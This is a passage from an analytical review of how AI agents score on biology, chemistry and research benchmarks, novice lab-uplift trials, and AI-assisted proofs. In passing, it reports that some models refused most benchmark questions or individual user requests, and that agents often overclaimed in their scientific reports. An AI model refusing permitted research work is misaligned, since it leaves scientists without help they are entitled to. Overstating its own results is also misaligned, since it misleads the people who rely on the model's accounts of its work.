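GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the points on average, which is much higher than its pass rate. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points but passed fewer than one in five attempts.

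LifeSciBench is only partly a combined benchmark. The model may browse the web, but it can't ask the user questions and gives only one final response. Just under half of the tasks have no attached files or links, which makes them more like open-ended exam questions. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of these tasks and 28.1% of the tasks with files or links.

OpenAI turned to more routine laboratory work in November 2026 with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

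*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from the older LAB-Bench, tests whether an agent can choose the next experiment. It uses 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees only what the laboratory knew at the time and has to commit to a next step. Each answer is graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory decided.

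GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, although Astra took a median of five minutes per task and Opus took 35. Each agent attempted each task only once, so these averages could easily be seven or eight points off. The grading also assumes that the laboratory made a good decision, so an agent that proposed a better experiment could lose points.

Agents do better when the instructions specify more of the method. The prompts in *BioAgent Bench* ask for particular output files from common analyses, such as finding genetic variants in DNA sequences. Leading agents could already complete these multi-step tasks in January 2026. On ABC-Bench, models outscored the human experts at programming a laboratory robot. The low scores on GeneBench therefore seem to come more from trouble deciding which analysis the data require than from an inability to carry it out.

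### Scores across fields

The table gives the best listed scores for benchmarks in several fields, including the scores already discussed for Terminal-Bench-Science, SWE-bench Science and the consulting tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score measures | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | 103 simulated genetics problems | Attempts with a correct answer | 33.2%, GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 |
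| GeneBench-Pro | 129 harder problems of the same kind | Attempts with a correct answer | 37.1%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| LifeSciBench | 750 tasks by life scientists | Responses earning 70% of the points | 36.1%, GPT-Rosalind, 2026 |
| LabBench | 20 past laboratory decisions | Criteria met | 40.8%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| MedChemBench | 99 drug-discovery cases from papers and patents | Credit earned | 84.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
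| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 tasks by researchers in several sciences | Tasks completed | 74.6%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| SWE-bench Science | 119 repairs to scientific software | Tasks completed | 47.9%, Claude Opus 5, August 2026 |
| Consulting tasks (Asthana and colleagues) | 70 business research tasks | Acceptable reports | 16%, o3-deep-research, 2026 |

These scores don't show which fields are hardest, because the benchmarks score work differently. A model that earned 60% of the credit on every task would score 60% on MedChemBench's measure and zero on LifeSciBench's pass rate. The models tested on the consulting tasks were also much older than those tested on the others. Newer models can also score low on professional work. The best model on GDPx, a benchmark of such work, scored 12% in November 2026.

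Some strong models are missing from the biology results. The first GeneBench paper has no scores for Anthropic's models because of restrictions in the company's terms of service. Later, OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its results for GeneBench-Pro and LifeSciBench because the models refused to answer most of the questions. A laboratory might reasonably care about refusals, since it can't use a model that won't answer, but refusals don't show whether the model could have done the work.

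### Real scores compared with the bounds

As explained earlier, if a model scores *a* on knowledge and *b* on execution, its success rate on tasks that need both must be between *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of the two scores. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes enough results to apply these limits to real scores, with GPQA Diamond as a proxy for knowledge and Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a proxy for execution.

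GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a knowledge test, and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent test. If it had the knowledge for 94.6% of the tasks in a combined benchmark and the agent skills for 37.3%, it would complete between 31.9% and 37.3% of them. It scored 32.3% on GeneBench-Pro, a combined benchmark, which is near the bottom of that range.

The next table shows the same calculation for the other models in OpenAI's announcement that have the necessary scores, and adds Terminal-Bench-Science as a second combined benchmark.

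| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Expected range | GeneBench-Pro | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 37.3% | 31.9–37.3% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.9% | 53.9–57.9% | 37.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 37.1–44.5% | – | 21.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 55.8% | 49.5–55.8% | – | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 52.6% | 46.3–52.6% | – | 30.0% |

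The method fails for GPT-6 Astra on GeneBench-Pro, where the model scored 17 points below the lower limit of its range. Sampling error on 129 problems is about four points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On Terminal-Bench-Science, three of the five models scored below their ranges and Astra scored above its own. Astra's high score could be due to chance, because that benchmark has only 70 tasks.

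Sol's apparent success on GeneBench-Pro also depends on which agent test is used to measure execution. Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark in the same announcement. Using that score would give a range of 67.3% to 72.7%, more than double Sol's actual GeneBench-Pro score.

The results suggest that the assumptions behind the bounds often fail, but the reason is unclear. GeneBench-Pro might require judgement that neither of the other tests measures, or its data analysis might be harder than the average Terminal-Bench task.

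GPQA adds almost nothing to these forecasts. All five models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, so the expected range is never more than about seven points wide and always ends at the agent score. A harder knowledge test might reveal gaps that GPQA no longer reveals.

The changes from Sol to Astra are more informative than the ranges. Astra scored 20.6 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 42.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, but only 4.8 points higher on GeneBench-Pro. This supports the complaint that general agent scores are a poor guide to research in a particular field, such as genetics, though the evidence comes from one pair of models from one company.

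Results from open-weight models provide some further support. OpenAI found that these models trailed its own by much more on GeneBench-Pro than their coding scores would suggest. GLM 5.2, for example, passed only 4.6% of attempts. OpenAI takes this as a sign that such models are more specialised in coding, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Differences in version and settings

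Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different versions of the benchmark. Sol scores 32.3% in OpenAI's announcement, which uses version 13 of GeneBench-Pro, but 28.7% in the June paper. The June score would put Sol just below its expected range instead of just inside it.

Comparing scores from different versions can also exaggerate progress. The software company Vellum compares a score of 37.8% for Astra with 28.7% for Sol, a gain of 9.1 points. The gain in OpenAI's table is about half as large.

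The settings vary too. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so one model's scores on GPQA, Terminal-Bench and GeneBench-Pro may come from three different settings. A laboratory that uses the model at one setting may not get all three scores. AstaBench, a set of scientific research tasks, addresses part of this problem by controlling cost and access to tools. This makes it easier to tell whether one agent did better than another because it worked better or because it had a larger budget or better tools.

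### Knowledge, execution or judgement

The papers describe failures of knowledge, execution and judgement, but the evidence for sorting them is uneven.

Li and Ho read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench and attributed the failures mainly to poor judgement. They concluded that in most failures the agent noticed a warning sign but didn't change its analysis in response, which they call a gap between noticing and acting.

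In one problem, the agent has to estimate how much of the variation in cortisol, a stress hormone, is due to genes. It needs to adjust for ancestry, but adjusting for too many measures of it removes part of the genetic effect the agent is trying to estimate. GPT-5.4 adjusted for 20 measures and got 12%. GPT-5.5 checked how much each measure mattered, kept two and got 40%, which was close to the correct answer.

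Another of their examples looks more like carelessness. GPT-5.4 found that the data for one genetic variant had the wrong sign and corrected it for part of the analysis, but then reported the uncorrected direction in its final answer.

A third kind of case is hard to classify. One GeneBench-Pro problem involves a drug that patients start at different times, partly because of how ill they are, and the drug in turn affects how ill they become. GPT-5.5 used a conventional survival model, which can't handle this feedback properly. GPT-5.6 Sol used a suitable method, a marginal structural model. It is unclear from the record of GPT-5.5's reasoning whether it didn't know the method or knew it but didn't realise that the problem called for it.

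One of the outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the biotechnology company Gencove, described the problems as a mixture of subject knowledge, data discrepancies and tool choice. Flagel thought most agents failed on the discrepancies because "They aren't cautious enough about data issues." This differs a little from Li and Ho's account, in which the agents usually notice such issues. Both could be right if agents notice an issue but underestimate its importance. But these are impressions from reading examples, and the sorting of failures would be more convincing if several people had independently classified a random sample.

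Repeated runs give firmer evidence that the failures aren't just random slips. GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of its attempts on GeneBench. An agent would get the same score if every problem had six decisions and it made each one correctly 79% of the time. In that case, fewer than 2% of the problems would remain unsolved after 14 attempts, the fewest any model made. But GPT-5.5 never solved 41.7% of the problems and solved 24.3% of them at least half the time. Some problems have longer chains of decisions, which would account for part of the difference. The rest suggests that the model repeatedly gets particular decisions wrong, or that some problems are faulty.

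LabBench comes closest to a direct test. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the necessary knowledge. But a hint can also give away part of the answer, and the study used only 20 tasks.

LifeSciBench provides more evidence of faulty execution. Models had trouble extracting information from large files and complex figures, and writing exact DNA sequences and chemical structures. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the criteria for sequences and structures, and Grok 4.3 met 18.0%. Models had a lower pass rate on tasks with files than on tasks without them, but this doesn't prove that the files caused the failures, because those tasks may have been harder in other ways.

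GPT-Rosalind's gains over GPT-5.5 also suggest that judgement and execution can improve separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was about 0.08 higher on criteria for explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising results, but only 0.001 higher on criteria that required it to construct something, such as a DNA sequence.

Missing knowledge has the least support as a cause of failure in these biology papers, perhaps because the models can look things up or already know most of the facts. It seems to have mattered more in Corral's chemistry tasks and in SWE-bench Science. There is reasonable evidence that poor judgement is a common cause of failure in difficult biological analyses, but not enough to say what share of failures it causes.

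### How builders make tasks difficult

Benchmark builders often remove or change tasks that current models can already do. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but a low first score then partly reflects how hard the builders tried to make the models fail.

GPT-5.5 passed 25.0% of attempts on the original GeneBench and 12.0% two months later on the new version, GeneBench-Pro. The score fell because Li and Ho had made the problems harder, partly by shifting the difficulty from cleaning up messy data to choosing the right statistical analysis.

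The 83 new and redesigned problems may have been much harder than the 46 originals that Li and Ho kept without major changes. If GPT-5.5 still passed 25% of attempts on those 46, it must have passed only about 5% on the other 83 to reach an overall score of 12.0%. The 5% estimate could be too low, because Li and Ho may have redesigned the problems that models found easiest.

OpenAI used its own GPT models to test and harden the problems, and suspected that this might disadvantage those models relative to other companies' models. There is little sign of that in the results, and the problems seem to have become harder for models in general. Between the two versions, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell by about half, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by nearly three-quarters, from 11.2% to 3.1%.

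In hardening the problems, Li and Ho looked for questions that models get wrong, but they also checked that the data supported the correct answer, that plausible mistakes gave different answers, and that agents failed at several decision points rather than at a single trick. These checks make the failures more meaningful. However, 12.0% is still not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would succeed at genetic analyses in general, because the problems weren't a random sample of geneticists' work.

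Reilly and colleagues likewise reworked LabBench tasks that a model passed easily. Many of a laboratory's ordinary decisions are probably easy, so agents would likely do better on a random sample of those decisions than on LabBench.

LifeSciBench is less exposed to this effect. Its reviewers checked whether each task was realistic, factually correct, clearly written and matched to its rubric, but didn't require models to fail it. About a fifth of the tasks were fairly easy, with at least three of the five models passing them at least half the time, but no model ever passed 171 of the tasks. Almost all of a separate group of 453 experts agreed that the tasks they reviewed resembled real work. LifeSciBench's 36.1% score is therefore better evidence of a general weakness than a similar score on GeneBench-Pro, although the task writers may still have favoured difficult problems over routine ones.

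### How quickly scores have risen

Later models score much higher than earlier ones on some combined benchmarks and only slightly higher on others. Each row of this table compares scores that appear to come from the same version of a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | GPT-5: 3.5% | GPT-5.5: 25.0% |
| GeneBench-Pro, June version | GPT-5.2: 4.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 28.7% |
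| GeneBench-Pro, version 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 32.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench Gold | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 60.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-5.6 Sol: 22.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 64.6% |
| MedChemBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 49.3% |
| MedChemBench, November version | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 58% | GPT-6 Astra: 83.3% |

The two MedChemBench rows compare the same pair of models. Astra led Sol by about two points on the internal version OpenAI used in September and by about 25 points in the results that EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) reported in November. Changes to the tasks, the grading or the harness could explain the difference. Someone who saw only one row would badly misjudge how much progress there had been in medicinal chemistry.

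In June, OpenAI said GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of 2026. The forecast was reasonable because Sol had scored almost six times as high as GPT-5.2, but Astra's 37.1% in September was still far from saturation.

Slow progress on GeneBench-Pro could mean that the judgement it tests is hard to improve, or that some problems are impossible to pass. In June, Sol never solved 45.7% of the problems. If a third of those had faulty reference answers, a perfect analyst would score only about 85%. Having experts attempt the unsolved problems without seeing the solutions would help distinguish between these explanations.

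Rapid progress is also ambiguous, because a developer may train a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's, which raises its score more than its ability to do other research in the field. OpenAI has published only ten of the GeneBench-Pro problems and given another 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for other developers to train on them, but it provides less assurance about OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI wrote the problems and knows exactly which skills they test.

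## Checks against laboratory trials, real requests and solved problems

A laboratory that relies on benchmark scores needs evidence that the scores predict performance on other work. Researchers have run laboratory trials and tested agents on real requests from scientists. AI systems have also solved famous open problems, which is evidence of research ability beyond benchmark scores.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

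*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practice in the techniques involved. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all running without safety filters.

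The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, and making cells produce a harmless virus. Two further tasks tested pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

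Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several outcomes, which makes a single significant result less convincing. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

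The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is better evidence against the large benefit many people expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and experienced forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a 27% success rate with models and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

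### The same generation of models on biology questions

Hong and colleagues chose their models because they scored highly on biology benchmarks, including one on joining DNA. A METR researcher helped run the trial, and METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Beginners also did much better on such questions when they could use models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight biology benchmarks. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower bound is just above the upper bound of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task.

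The comparison is rough because one ratio is based on correct answers and the other on completed laboratory tasks, and because only ten of the 57 people worked on the question sets, while the rest did programming tasks. Even so, a forecast of the laboratory gain based on the gain on questions would probably have been far too high.

One possible reason is that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

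In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found another reason in the participants' notebooks and chat records. They followed the 77 participants who had access to models through the DNA-joining task and recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA-joining task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
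| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had no workable plan in their last attempt, while 17 had one and still failed. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right pieces, because it included those who requested the right pieces along with wrong ones. On that count, only 21% of people with the right pieces succeeded, which made hand skills look like the main obstacle. On the new count, 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded. (That figure may be flattering, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory.)

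Choosing the pieces requires only a computer and the DNA sequences, so poor laboratory technique can't explain those failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Experts usually write benchmark questions and include the necessary details, whereas a beginner may leave out something the answer depends on. The models' high scores on DNA questions therefore poorly predicted results even on the part of the task that needed no laboratory skill.

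### Later trials and agents working alone

The trial measured how much models help beginners, not how well an agent would do the work by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often scored higher than beginners who used them.

There is less evidence about agents in the laboratory. In ABC-Bench's laboratory check, a robot running AI-written scripts joined DNA correctly, though a person passed error messages back to the model. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments in a real laboratory, while researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Both show that such work is possible, but neither compares agents with people or other ways of doing the experiments.

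A repeat of the trial with newer models would show whether better advice leads to more success. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could bring a larger benefit, because these models no longer make several of the old mistakes. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. Scores on those difficult tasks would be the most useful to compare with a new trial's results.

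Larger studies are feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of a pre-release model with internet access involving 527 teams of non-experts. A laboratory trial can also cost less than a benchmark. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the question set LAB-Bench. It considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

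METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that compared two AI models with each other, rather than AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a language model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. A person can time such a program after every change, so bad advice is much easier to detect than it was for the beginners joining DNA.

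Scientists' wider experience seems to fit this contrast. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### First requests from a company's users

Brueckner and colleagues drew the tasks for K-Bench at random from requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, their company's research agent, whereas most benchmark builders choose or write their tasks. They took the first message from each of 200 sessions, along with any attached files, and dropped 22 because at least one model refused the request. In August 2026, nine models each attempted the remaining 178 requests, for a total of 1,602 runs.

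These requests are less tidy than most benchmark tasks. About 70% came with files, and many stated only part of the goal. The shortest quarter had a median length of 96 characters, roughly one sentence, while the longest quarter had a median of more than 6,000. All nine models did worse on the longest requests than on the shortest. Extra files lowered the weaker models' scores but barely affected the strongest.

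The requests had no answer key, so three language models graded the work without being told which model had produced it. They opened the output files and gave scores from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 7.62. In 40.1% of runs, at least two of the three graders rated the work fully successful.

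Scores averaged 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and every model scored lower on accuracy. Judges most often criticised agents for overclaiming, which they recorded in 31.4% of assessments. Asthana and colleagues' human graders had found a similar weakness in consulting reports, where good presentation was a poor indicator of accurate data.

No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows whether scientists would accept the work that the judges rated 8. First place also depends on a judge that was one of the contestants, as it did in SciWorkBench:

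| Judge | Average for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

Without its own scores, Sol would have come second. The judges agreed much more on the overall order of the nine models, which makes that order more reliable than the first place or the exact scores.

K-Dense also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells an agent with specialist databases and skill files, and K-Bench tested the models without them, so low scores could make the product look more necessary. Outsiders can't rerun the tests because the requests contain users' private material. The agents answered only the first message, whereas a real user could have corrected a misunderstanding in a follow-up.

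### Requests from the middle of a project

Later messages in a session with an agent often depend on earlier work, while the first message rarely does. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from the middle of researchers' own sessions with agents. Each task gives the agent the researcher's next request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that point, which may include outdated drafts and failed attempts.

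A language model grades the agent's work on each task against a list of yes-or-no requirements, 15.6 on average, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models each succeeded in fewer than 40%. With partial credit, the two leaders scored 92.7% and 90.2%. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's failed runs missed only one or two requirements.

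Lin and colleagues then rescored the same work using only part of each list. The first column of the next table covers requirements from the current request and from general professional standards. The second adds requirements from earlier decisions or from papers, code and results in the project.

| Model | Current request and general standards | With earlier decisions and project materials |
|---|---|---|
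| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Adding requirements can never raise an all-or-nothing score, so part of the fall comes from the scoring method. The differences between models are more informative. The three models would have been rated equal on a test that ignored the project's history, but DeepSeek succeeded almost 12 percentage points more often than Kimi when the scoring included that history.

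One task was to repair a program that learns to match photographs with 3D scans. Two runs got the training working again, but only one kept the method in the project's reference paper. The other changed how the program measured distances and labelled matches. The second run resembles the invented blood-sample case, in which an agent repairs the script but produces a results file from the wrong labels.

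Coding ability also did not reliably predict performance on the rest of the work. Kimi K3 ranked third of seven on coding requirements but last on writing and second to last on running experiments. The models' average success rate was 71.3% for coding, 59.5% for research design and 57.4% for running experiments.

ARE-bench doesn't show how often agents would succeed at ordinary requests, because Lin and colleagues kept only requests of medium or high difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex while the other models ran in Claude Code, so the harness may explain part of its lead. The exact success rates also depend on the judge. Two alternative judges agreed on 92.8% of individual requirements. If their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every requirement of an average task only about 31% of the time. Changing the judge had little effect on the models' ranking.

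### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

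Claude had human help with the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve.

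These results are strong evidence of research ability as defined earlier, since the problems were open and the answers are defensible. They don't show an ability to handle messy evidence, such as mislabelled samples, because proofs don't involve any.

The conditions were also very different from those of a benchmark. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, or about 100 years of work in total if they all ran throughout. In the LabBench tests by Reilly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and had one attempt at each.

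An automatic check makes such a large search worthwhile. If one attempt in 1,000 at a problem succeeds, 10,000 attempts produce about ten correct answers, and a proof checker rejects the other 9,990. In a field without a proof checker, a reviewer might accept every correct answer and only 5% of the wrong ones. That would still let through about 500 wrong answers, so an accepted answer would have only about a 2% chance of being right.

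The proofs are therefore most informative about fields where checking is easy and reliable. These include parts of other sciences, such as Song, Lu and colleagues' search for metal complexes, in which models used feedback to improve their proposals. But no program can determine whether a laboratory's analysis has dealt with every fault in its data.

An experiment can also leave part of a claim open. In 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that a language model trained on genetic sequences had generated new viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) disputes that the viruses were really new, comparing the work to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, then prompting it with the opening and getting much the same poem back. A laboratory can test whether a virus works, but whether it is new enough to count as a discovery is a matter of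 judgement.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists raised a related objection to the proofs. They wrote that AI can now solve major problems, but that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. By that standard, even a correct proof of a famous conjecture has limited construct validity as a measure of mathematical research.

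### Agreement and disagreement with benchmark scores

The benchmark scores discussed so far were of little specific use in predicting the proofs. The best models had already nearly saturated GPQA. Epoch AI's analysis of models from 2024 and 2025 found Claude models weaker at advanced mathematics than expected from their general capability, yet Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later. Anthropic may have changed its training in the meantime, which is one reason an old pattern in scores can mislead.

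Scores on combined biology benchmarks would also have been misleading as a measure of general research ability. In September 2026, the month OpenAI published its result on fluid flow, the best score on GeneBench-Pro was 37.1%. A model's ability to search for a proof also doesn't show that it can choose the right analysis for a set of medical records.

Agents failed on real requests in much the same way as on combined benchmarks. In K-Bench and ARE-bench, they often produced complete, readable work that contained a scientific mistake, as they did on GeneBench. This somewhat supports the view that combined tasks measure a weakness that matters in practice, although language models did most of the grading on real requests.

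The size of the gaps between models carries over less well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3.3%. On K-Bench, most of the judges considered Opus fully successful on 75% of requests and Luna on 60%. Sol, one of the three judges, may have favoured Luna because both models come from the same company, but the other two judges still ranked Luna fourth of nine. The most likely explanation for the smaller gap is that K-Bench includes easy requests, while Terminal-Bench-Science contains only tasks that strong models found hard. A laboratory that relied on the harder benchmark could pay for a stronger model when Luna would do the work well enough. Luna costs about $0.15 per request, compared with $8.51 for Sol.

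Differences in scoring can also make results seem to conflict. According to Lin and colleagues, the developer of Qwen3.8-Max reports a score of 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, which tests whether agents can write the code needed to replicate a paper. That score gives partial credit. On ARE-bench, the same model scored 85.5% with partial credit but succeeded on only 37.8% of tasks when every part of the work had to be right. Most of the gap between 93.0% and 37.8% therefore comes from the stricter scoring.
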